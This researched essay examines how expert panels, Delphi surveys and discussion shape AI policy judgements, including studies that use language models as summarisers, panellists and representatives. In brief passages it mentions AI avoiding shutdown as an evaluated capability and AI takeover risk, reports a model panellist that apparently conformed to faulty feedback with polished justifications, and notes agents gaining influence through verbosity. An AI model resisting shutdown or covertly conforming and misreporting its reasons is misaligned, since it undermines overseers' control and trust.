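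Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leans, which psychologists call group polarisation. Suppose 12 panellists mostly rate the audit statement 4. During discussion, each will hear several new arguments for audits and perhaps one against, and some will move to 5. Their moves are reasonable, but the balance of arguments they heard depended on who was invited, so the stronger agreement adds little evidence that audits are a good idea. Written rationales from a one-sided panel would also be one-sided, unless the organisers gave both sides equal space.

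Groups also fail, less visibly, by not sharing what only one member knows. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus published an experiment in which small groups of students discussed candidates for student president. Each student received only part of the information, chosen so that the best candidate looked mediocre to each member and good only to someone who had all the facts. Together, the members of each group had enough information to find the best candidate, but most groups did not. They spent their time on facts that several members already knew and that supported their existing preferences.

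A calculation shows how this can happen without anyone holding back on purpose. Five experts compare audits with incident reports. All five know the same three facts in favour of incident reports. There are also five facts in favour of audits, but each expert knows just one of them. From where each expert sits, incident reports are ahead by three to one, although the complete list favours audits by five to three. Suppose every expert has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. The chance that the group hears a particular fact is

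1 − 0.6ⁿ

where n is the number of people who know it. This is 92 per cent for a fact that all five know and 40 per cent for a fact that one knows. On average, the group will hear 2.8 facts for incident reports and 2.0 for audits. The discussion narrows the gap but still points the wrong way.

A later meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups with information divided in this way were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes found that memory errors are a further problem. Group members can correct someone who misremembers a fact they all know, but not someone who misremembers a fact that only that person knew.

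AI policy panels are especially likely to miss information that only one member has. A company engineer may be the only one who knows how long a safety test takes, and a civil servant the only one who knows how few auditors have applied for a licence. A Delphi survey doesn't automatically bring out this information, because a panellist asked for one reason will often write the obvious one. Both methods would probably work better if the organisers asked each expert, before the panel shares any views, what they know that the others may not.

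### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Most experiments on discussion last an hour or two. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute gave 22 people who disagreed about AI risk eight weeks to discuss it. Eleven were specialists worried about AI, referred by staff of the study's funder or others in the effective altruism community. The other 11 were sceptics, mainly "superforecasters" with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for the sources of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

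Concerned and sceptical participants forecast the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The debate did not cause all of this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

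Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement did not seem to come from a failure to listen. Rosenberg and colleagues traced it to four expectations: how soon AI will far surpass people, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI, and how well society will respond. These expectations rested on different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

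The discussion also showed that the two groups agreed more than their headline forecasts suggested. The median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, compared with 40 per cent among the concerned. The groups disagreed much more about timing and about extinction itself than about whether AI could eventually turn out very badly. Several sceptics regarded their own low forecasts as worryingly high. One thought that a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance. A reader who saw only this person's probabilities would probably have guessed that they opposed strict measures.

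*Why They Disagree* (2025) takes the study as evidence that people disagree about AI risk mainly because they have different causal models, forecasts and ideas of intelligence and control, rather than because their morals conflict. It reached the same conclusion by analysing interviews on a popular podcast, without involving the speakers. Policy organisers may therefore be able to work out much of where and why people disagree from what they have already said in public, although this doesn't let organisers ask follow-up questions.

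A factual disagreement can still last for decades. Participants looked for events that would settle part of the argument by 2030. One of the best they found was whether the evaluator now called METR would conclude that AI systems had certain autonomous abilities, including avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 per cent.

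Opponents sometimes move further than this. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their scientific rivals, found that about 34 per cent reported a change of belief and 24 per cent reported none. Another 41 per cent said it was complicated, often because both theories had changed a little. These scholars had usually run a study together and had new results to consider, whereas forecasts for 2100 could not be tested by experiment.

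### When opinions move

A survey that measures opinions only before and after a discussion can't separate the effect of talking from that of thinking. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. Their 1,173 participants were members of the US public, not experts. They read a neutral summary of one policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, and rated the policy on a seven-point scale. They rated it again after a seven-minute task, and a third time after discussing it by text in anonymous groups of three.

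For the seven-minute task, some participants wrote down their view, what they knew and assumed, and how an opponent might reason. Others went through similar questions with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral. A control group watched an unrelated video.

| Task before the discussion | Average change during the task | Average change from first to last rating | Narrowing of the group's range during discussion |
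|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated video | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Reflection alone | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Reflection with a chatbot | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The changes include movement in either direction. People who watched the video had nothing new to think about, so their change of 0.24 mostly shows how much ratings drift when people answer twice. Reflecting alone added only 0.06 to that. During the discussion, the video group's ratings changed by 0.70 and the chatbot group's by 0.55. By the end, all three groups had moved about equally far. Reflection with the chatbot seems to have led people to make some changes earlier that they would otherwise have made during the discussion.

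Reflection alone also left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did, perhaps because people thinking alone mainly rehearse the case for their own side. The difference was small, and Li and colleagues did not adjust this exploratory result for the number of comparisons they made. Discussion, by contrast, narrowed the distance between the most extreme members of each group in all three conditions. This fits the research on polarisation, because polarisation is a risk mainly when most members lean the same way, and 303 of the 391 groups had members on both sides of the question.

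Earlier research on citizens' juries, which Li and colleagues cite, found that jurors' attitudes changed more while they gathered information and reflected alone than during formal discussion. The timing of the first measurement may explain the difference, because the jurors' private phase included learning about the subject, while Li and colleagues' participants had read the summary before their first rating. Delphi falls between private reflection and discussion, since panellists think alone but read other people's written arguments. Neither study tested that combination.

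Experts who have argued about AI policy for years may also hear fewer new arguments in a discussion than people who first read about a policy that morning. The views of Rosenberg and colleagues' participants changed little over eight weeks, so adding a discussion to an expert panel will probably explain more ratings than it changes.

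## Designs that combine ratings with discussion, and the use of language models

Organisers who want both private ratings and discussion can hold a workshop before the survey, a discussion between two private ratings, or a meeting afterwards. Some have also begun to use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for part of the work.

### Before, between or after

A workshop before the survey improves the statements. In the invented audit survey, a short conversation before the first round would probably have shown that people read "independent" and "release" differently. But if the same people serve on the panel, their first ratings are not independent of one another, because they have already heard who favours audits and how confidently. Organisers can avoid this by inviting different people to the workshop.

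When panellists rate the items before and after a discussion, the first rating records what each of them initially thought, and the second lets them disagree with the group in private. They lose some anonymity during the discussion, since it is hard to defend a rating aloud without revealing it.

Holding a meeting after the survey does not change the survey's figures, and it reserves expensive meeting time for the statements that the ratings did not settle. However, those are not always the statements that most need discussion. The people with hidden conditions in the previous section had agreed with the audit statement, so at a threshold of 75 per cent the statement would have passed without anyone discovering those conditions. Also, if participants reword a statement at the meeting, nobody knows how the absent panellists would have rated the new version.

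The five designs below differ in what participants see and when they lose their anonymity:

| Design | What participants see before discussing | When anonymity ends |
|---|---|---|
| RAND/UCLA method | Their own ratings and the group's, without names | At the meeting, though the final ratings are private |
| ExpertLens | The same, on a website | It need not end, because they can write under code names |
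| IDEA protocol | The group's first estimates | When they explain their estimates to one another |
| Grading of AI safety frameworks | Combined grades and an anonymous summary of reasons | At the workshop |
| CANGARU | Combined ratings and comments | At the final meeting, for those who attend |

### Rating, talking and rating again

RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed the RAND/UCLA method in the 1980s to judge which patients should have a particular medical procedure. A panel of typically nine doctors reads a review of the evidence. Each doctor then works alone, rating the procedure for a long list of patient descriptions from 1 (highly inappropriate) to 9 (highly appropriate). The doctors then meet, and a moderator focuses the discussion on the descriptions they disagree about. After the meeting, they rate everything again in private.

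The moderator does not press for agreement, and the scoring rule prevents a majority from overriding a sizable minority. In the classic version for nine members, a procedure is classed as "uncertain" if at least three ratings are between 1 and 3 and at least three are between 7 and 9. If five doctors give an 8, one a 5 and three a 2, the median is 8, but the procedure is still "uncertain". A policy panel could use the same rule to keep the median from hiding a serious split.

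In 1998, Paul Shekelle and colleagues published a test in which three separate panels judged each of two procedures. The panels agreed moderately on which operations were inappropriate, with a kappa of 0.52 for operations to restore blood flow to the heart and 0.51 for hysterectomies. They agreed much more on when the heart operations were necessary (0.83). The test measured how closely separate panels' conclusions matched, but not whether the meetings improved those conclusions.

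ExpertLens, RAND's online platform, follows the same order but replaces the meeting with a moderated discussion board, where panellists can post under code names over several days. A junior researcher could ask the head of a regulator whether "release" includes a company's internal use, and neither would know who the other was. Panellists can therefore ask follow-up questions, as in a live discussion, while keeping much of the anonymity of a Delphi survey.

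Dmitry Khodyakov and colleagues at RAND tested the platform in 2011 with 119 people in four parallel panels. The panels had to decide which features define "continuous quality improvement", a management approach used in health care. Disagreement within the panels fell on 36 of 43 judgements after feedback and discussion. But the four panels agreed with one another on only five of the 11 features, with a kappa of 0.36. Only 62 per cent of those who gave first ratings posted on the discussion boards, so a good question may go unanswered.

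### The IDEA protocol in AI risk modelling

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) collects numerical estimates rather than approval ratings. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) used it in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to estimate how much language models add to the risk of cyberattacks. In one of their example questions, experts read a description of the hardest coding task that a hypothetical model can solve, then estimate how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to that model could develop a certain type of malware.

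Each expert investigates every question alone and gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their first estimates, while people with a strong forecasting record question their reasoning. The experts can then revise their estimates, and the organisers combine the results.

How the organisers combine the experts' estimates can matter as much as the discussion. Suppose an attack needs two steps. One expert gives the first step a 90 per cent chance of success and the second a 10 per cent chance, while another expert gives the reverse. Both think the attack has a 9 per cent chance of succeeding (0.9 × 0.1). If the organisers average the estimates for each step first, they get 50 per cent for each step and 25 per cent for the attack, which neither expert believes. Murray and colleagues avoid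 this by taking all the estimates in each run of their simulation from a single expert and then pooling the runs. This also keeps the experts' disagreement visible in the final distribution.

The best evidence for the protocol comes from a field where outcomes are known quickly. Victoria Hemming and colleagues had 76 people in eight groups predict 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. They reported in 2018 that pooled estimates were almost always better than individual ones, and that both improved after the discussion round. All eight groups took part in the discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from people reconsidering their estimates rather than from the discussion itself. Nobody can yet check most of the AI estimates against outcomes.

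Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities with reasons, after falsifying three of the probabilities and the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but one expert's result is weak evidence that a panel would notice such errors, especially late in a long exercise. A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and cybersecurity.

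In the audit example, the IDEA protocol would suit forecasting how many qualified auditors there will be in two years, but not judging whether audits should be compulsory.

### A proposal for grading safety frameworks

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a similar sequence for judging the documents in which AI companies explain how they will keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. Experts would privately grade each framework from A to F on seven criteria, such as its credibility and how likely the company is to comply with it. They would then read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons and discuss it in a workshop, after which they could change their grades. The organisers could repeat these steps, but the experts would not have to reach a consensus.

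Alaga and colleagues warn that participants might follow "leading" experts instead of the strongest arguments. They have no results on how often this would happen, but organisers could check by comparing grades from before and after the workshop. If most of the changes are towards the grades given by the two or three best-known participants, those people's reputations probably influenced the others more than their arguments did.

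Outside experts in a workshop also lack facts that only the company has. They can judge from the text whether a commitment is clear, but not whether the staff responsible for it have enough time and money. To check this, Alaga and colleagues suggest an audit with access to confidential information. They regard expert agreement that a framework would work as weaker evidence than experiments or case studies, because experts might be biased.

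### CANGARU: a survey first and a meeting last

The CANGARU project set out to write international guidelines on how researchers may use language models and how they should disclose that use. In *Development of the ChatGPT, Generative Artificial Intelligence and Natural Large Language Models*, Cacciamani, Eppler and colleagues (2023) planned a survey of at least 200 people with up to three rounds. Statements with at least 80 per cent endorsement would go to a consensus meeting without a second vote. A core team, which included journal editors and representatives of publishing bodies, would decide which borderline statements to send to the meeting.

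It is unclear whether mild agreement counts towards the 80 per cent threshold. The scale has separate points for "strong agreement" and "mild agreement", and the protocol describes statements that pass as having "strong agreement (≥80% endorsement)". If half the panel agreed strongly and 35 per cent mildly, support would be 85 per cent with mild agreement included and 50 per cent without it.

At the meeting, the core team and volunteers from the survey would have considerable power over the result, because they could reword statements that had already passed. After a trial of the guidelines, the core team could still add, remove, merge or split items, with the approval of those who had been at the meeting. This is a sensible way to produce clear guidelines, but a reported "80 per cent of experts agreed" might refer to a sentence that is no longer in the document. The organisers could prevent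 this by sending the final wording to the whole panel for one last private rating.

The CANGARU project planned to publish its guidelines in March 2024, but in April it hoped to finish by August, according to infoDOCKET's *Should Researchers Use AI to Write Papers?* (2024). Library Learning Space (2024) reported in April that 4,000 researchers were due to comment on the guidelines in the coming months. The final guidelines do not seem to have appeared. EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for other study designs*, a register with entries from as late as 2026, still lists CANGARU.

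The CANGARU team did publish one of its preparatory studies, *Publishers’ and journals’ instructions to authors on use of generative artificial intelligence* (Ganjavi, Eppler and colleagues, 2024), which examined existing rules. Meanwhile, a smaller project with a similar aim finished its work. *Reporting guideline for the use of Generative Artificial intelligence tools* presents a guideline for medical research that 51 experts from 26 countries produced through two Delphi rounds and online meetings. A broad survey followed by a meeting, a trial and further approval takes a long time in a field that changes within months, though CANGARU's design may not be the cause of its delay.

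### Language models as summarisers

Summarising comments is among the most tedious jobs in a Delphi survey, and organisers can give it to a language model, as they did in the 272-expert study. A model can process hundreds of rationales in minutes and has no position on audits to defend. But it can distort what panellists wrote, most obviously by dropping conditions. For example, it may shorten "I support audits if they take less than 60 days" to "supports audits", losing what might have been the most useful part of the comment.

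In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models often stated findings more broadly than the originals had. In a direct comparison with summaries written by people, the odds of an overly broad claim were nearly five times higher for the models. Newer models may do better, and panel comments differ from scientific papers, so organisers need to test the model on their own material.

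People's preferences are a poor test of whether a summary represents a group's views accurately. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, cite earlier research in which participants often preferred a language model's statement of their group's views to one by a human mediator. A statement can please most of a group because it leaves out an awkward objection. It would be more informative to ask each panellist whether the summary includes their reason and its conditions, and to report the minority's answers separately. Panellists in the 272-expert study could also read other people's comments, which gave them a chance to notice what a summary had missed.

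### A model alongside six experts

In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), Speed and Metwally had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answer the same questions as small panels of experienced professionals. They tested the design in three stages, all on health or fitness. Google funded the work and employed both researchers.

They first asked Gemini to reproduce the conclusions of six published expert groups, using only sources from before each group's work. The results section reports that Gemini fully matched 38 of 40 conclusions (95 per cent), but the discussion section gives the figure as 84 per cent of 32. Both figures are high, but the six publications date from 2012 to 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in 2025. Even with its sources restricted, it may have remembered some conclusions from training instead of working them out.

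The next test avoided part of this problem by using new human answers. Six sleep specialists and Gemini separately rated 20 statements about insomnia, and Gemini agreed with the majority on 19. The exception concerned a newer class of sleeping pill, which Gemini endorsed without reservation while the specialists were divided and cautious. The statements came from an earlier study that had ended in consensus. If the specialists agreed with nearly all of them, a respondent who ticked "agree" every time would have scored about as well as Gemini. The 95 per cent agreement can't count as evidence of judgement until it is compared with that baseline.

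The specialists and Gemini differed more in their reasons than in their ratings. The specialists drew on personal experience and practical constraints, while Gemini used neither and relied mostly on published evidence and general conditions. On a policy panel, this difference would matter most for judging feasibility. A former regulator may know that an inspection team takes two years to recruit, even if nobody has published this.

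In the last stage, two panels of six coaches and sports academics rated statements about physical training. On strength training, Speed and Metwally sorted all 159 topics into three kinds of consensus:

| Kind of consensus | Rule | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | At least 75% on one side, with shared reasons | 60 |
| Conditional | Varied ratings, but reasons that fit together once conditions are stated | 94 |
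| Operational | 67 to 74% on one side, with only minor reservations | 5 |

Only the strong and operational topics, 41 per cent of the total, would clearly have counted on ratings alone. The conditional category is a good idea because it records the "yes, if" answers that a percentage hides. But it depends heavily on whoever decides that the reasons fit together. Here a single facilitator made that decision, coded the reasons, and judged that a sixth expert added nothing new. Having a second person classify the same answers independently would have shown how far the result depended on the facilitator.

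The panellists rated the training statements only once, so this was not a Delphi survey in the usual sense. Speed and Metwally think Gemini helped to clarify disagreements and made small panels sufficient, but the study had no similar panel without Gemini, and six experienced people might have done as well without it.

### A panel with no people

In *(Ψ) PSI-Delphi* (December 2025), Khan and Prithula replaced the human panel with the language models Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek v3. They asked the models to rate, from 5 to 10, how strongly regulation of AI in education should protect each of six things. The models first had to restate the task to show that they had understood it. They then gave scores and reasons, saw one another's anonymous answers, and scored the items again.

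The models' final ratings were 10 for students, 9.5 for the reliability of knowledge, 8.67 for society, 8 for data, 7 for educational processes and 5.67 for institutions. Kendall's W, which measures how closely the models' rankings agreed, was 0.98 in the first round and almost 1 in the second. No human experts answered the questions, so the experiment tested only whether the models agreed with one another.

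Even their first-round agreement was probably lower than that. The first-round chart shows one model's score for institutions as 5, but the model's second-round notes give that earlier score as 7. Its notes on four other items conflict with the chart in the same way. The organisers seem to have entered its scores in the order it listed them, which put them under the wrong headings. With the scores from the notes, W falls to 0.87, and the intraclass correlation, which measures agreement on the scores themselves, falls from 0.92 to 0.75.

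The other two models quoted figures from the faulty calculation, so the feedback they received had evidently overstated how much the group agreed. The model with the misplaced scores then changed five of its six answers, after which its scores matched those of one of the other models on every item except society. A person who did this would be suspected of conforming, and the model's polished reasons for the changes do not rule that out.

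Khan and Prithula recommend the method for early exploration, with human experts checking the results. Murray and colleagues had a similar purpose when they simulated five cybersecurity experts by giving one language model five different professional profiles. They did compare the results with human answers, and found that the model closely followed the trend and reasoning of one of two expert groups. The model's estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points when the researchers described the same ability with two different benchmarks, which shows that the estimates were consistent but not that they were accurate.

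### What agreement among models is worth

When experts agree on a fact, their agreement is evidence because they might have made different mistakes. The more their mistakes overlap, the less each additional expert adds. If n people make errors of similar size and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, their average is only as accurate as that of this many independent people:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

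If the errors of language models had a hypothetical correlation of 0.8, three models would provide as much information as 1.15 independent ones, and a hundred would provide as much as 1.25. Human experts' errors can also be correlated, since experts read the same journals and attend the same conferences. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.3, twenty experts would provide as much information as about three independent ones. Adding more models, or more profiles for one model, can't correct an error that they all learned from the same texts.

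Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that they share mistakes. On one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options, random mistakes would match a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Agreement between ChatGPT and Gemini is therefore weaker evidence for a claim than agreement between two specialists who learned about it in different ways.

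When opposing camps agree on a policy question, their agreement at least shows that a coalition is possible. Agreement among language models can at best predict what companies and campaigners would accept, because the models don't pay compliance costs and aren't accountable to an organization's members.

Organisers could test those predictions by recording, before a new panel answers, how the models expect company staff, academics and campaigners to rate each statement. They could then compare the models' errors with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that every group will agree. The statements should be new, so that the models can't have read the answers. If the models did well, organisers could use them to find confusing or one-sided statements before taking up experts' time. They would still need the experts' ratings to check the predictions.

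### AI representatives in a policy discussion

Anthis and colleagues tried a different arrangement, in which an AI agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Their 746 participants were members of the US public. Each went through three procedures, on different AI safety topics, to divide a budget among four priorities:

| Procedure | What the participant did | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
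|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued in person with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| AI representative | Gave an interview, then an agent argued for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview, then one model wrote the budget | 6.1 |

The participant was the only human in the "direct discussion". Anthis and colleagues asked participants to compare AI representatives with a discussion among humans, which the participants had not tried in the study, and opinion split evenly.

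Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, but that figure matches only one of their three measures of satisfaction. The published effects give about 58 per cent for participants' direct comparison of the procedures and 40 per cent for ratings during the process. Participants found representatives almost as fair as taking part themselves, and the difference was not statistically significant. None of these measures assesses the quality of the budgets.

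Participants changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after a direct discussion and 13.9 after sending a representative. Part of both changes may have occurred only because people's answers tend to shift when they are asked twice. The small difference between the two still suggests a drawback of delegation, since people who send a representative aren't there to hear a good argument.

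Before involving people, Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 discussions in which agents represented simulated people and drafted rules for large groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers switched to budgets because, with a fixed sum, spending more on one priority leaves less for the others. An experienced chair would be suspicious of a human committee that agreed so easily, and consensus among agents should be treated with the same caution.

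In almost 6,000 further simulations with budgets, agents had more influence if they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, and those based on Claude Opus 5 had the most. Delphi was designed to stop the most talkative person from swaying the group, but in these simulations talkative agents had an advantage. If participants knew this, they could all tell their agents to write more and cooperate less. Organisers could limit the length of messages and give everyone the same model, but 80 per cent of the human participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.
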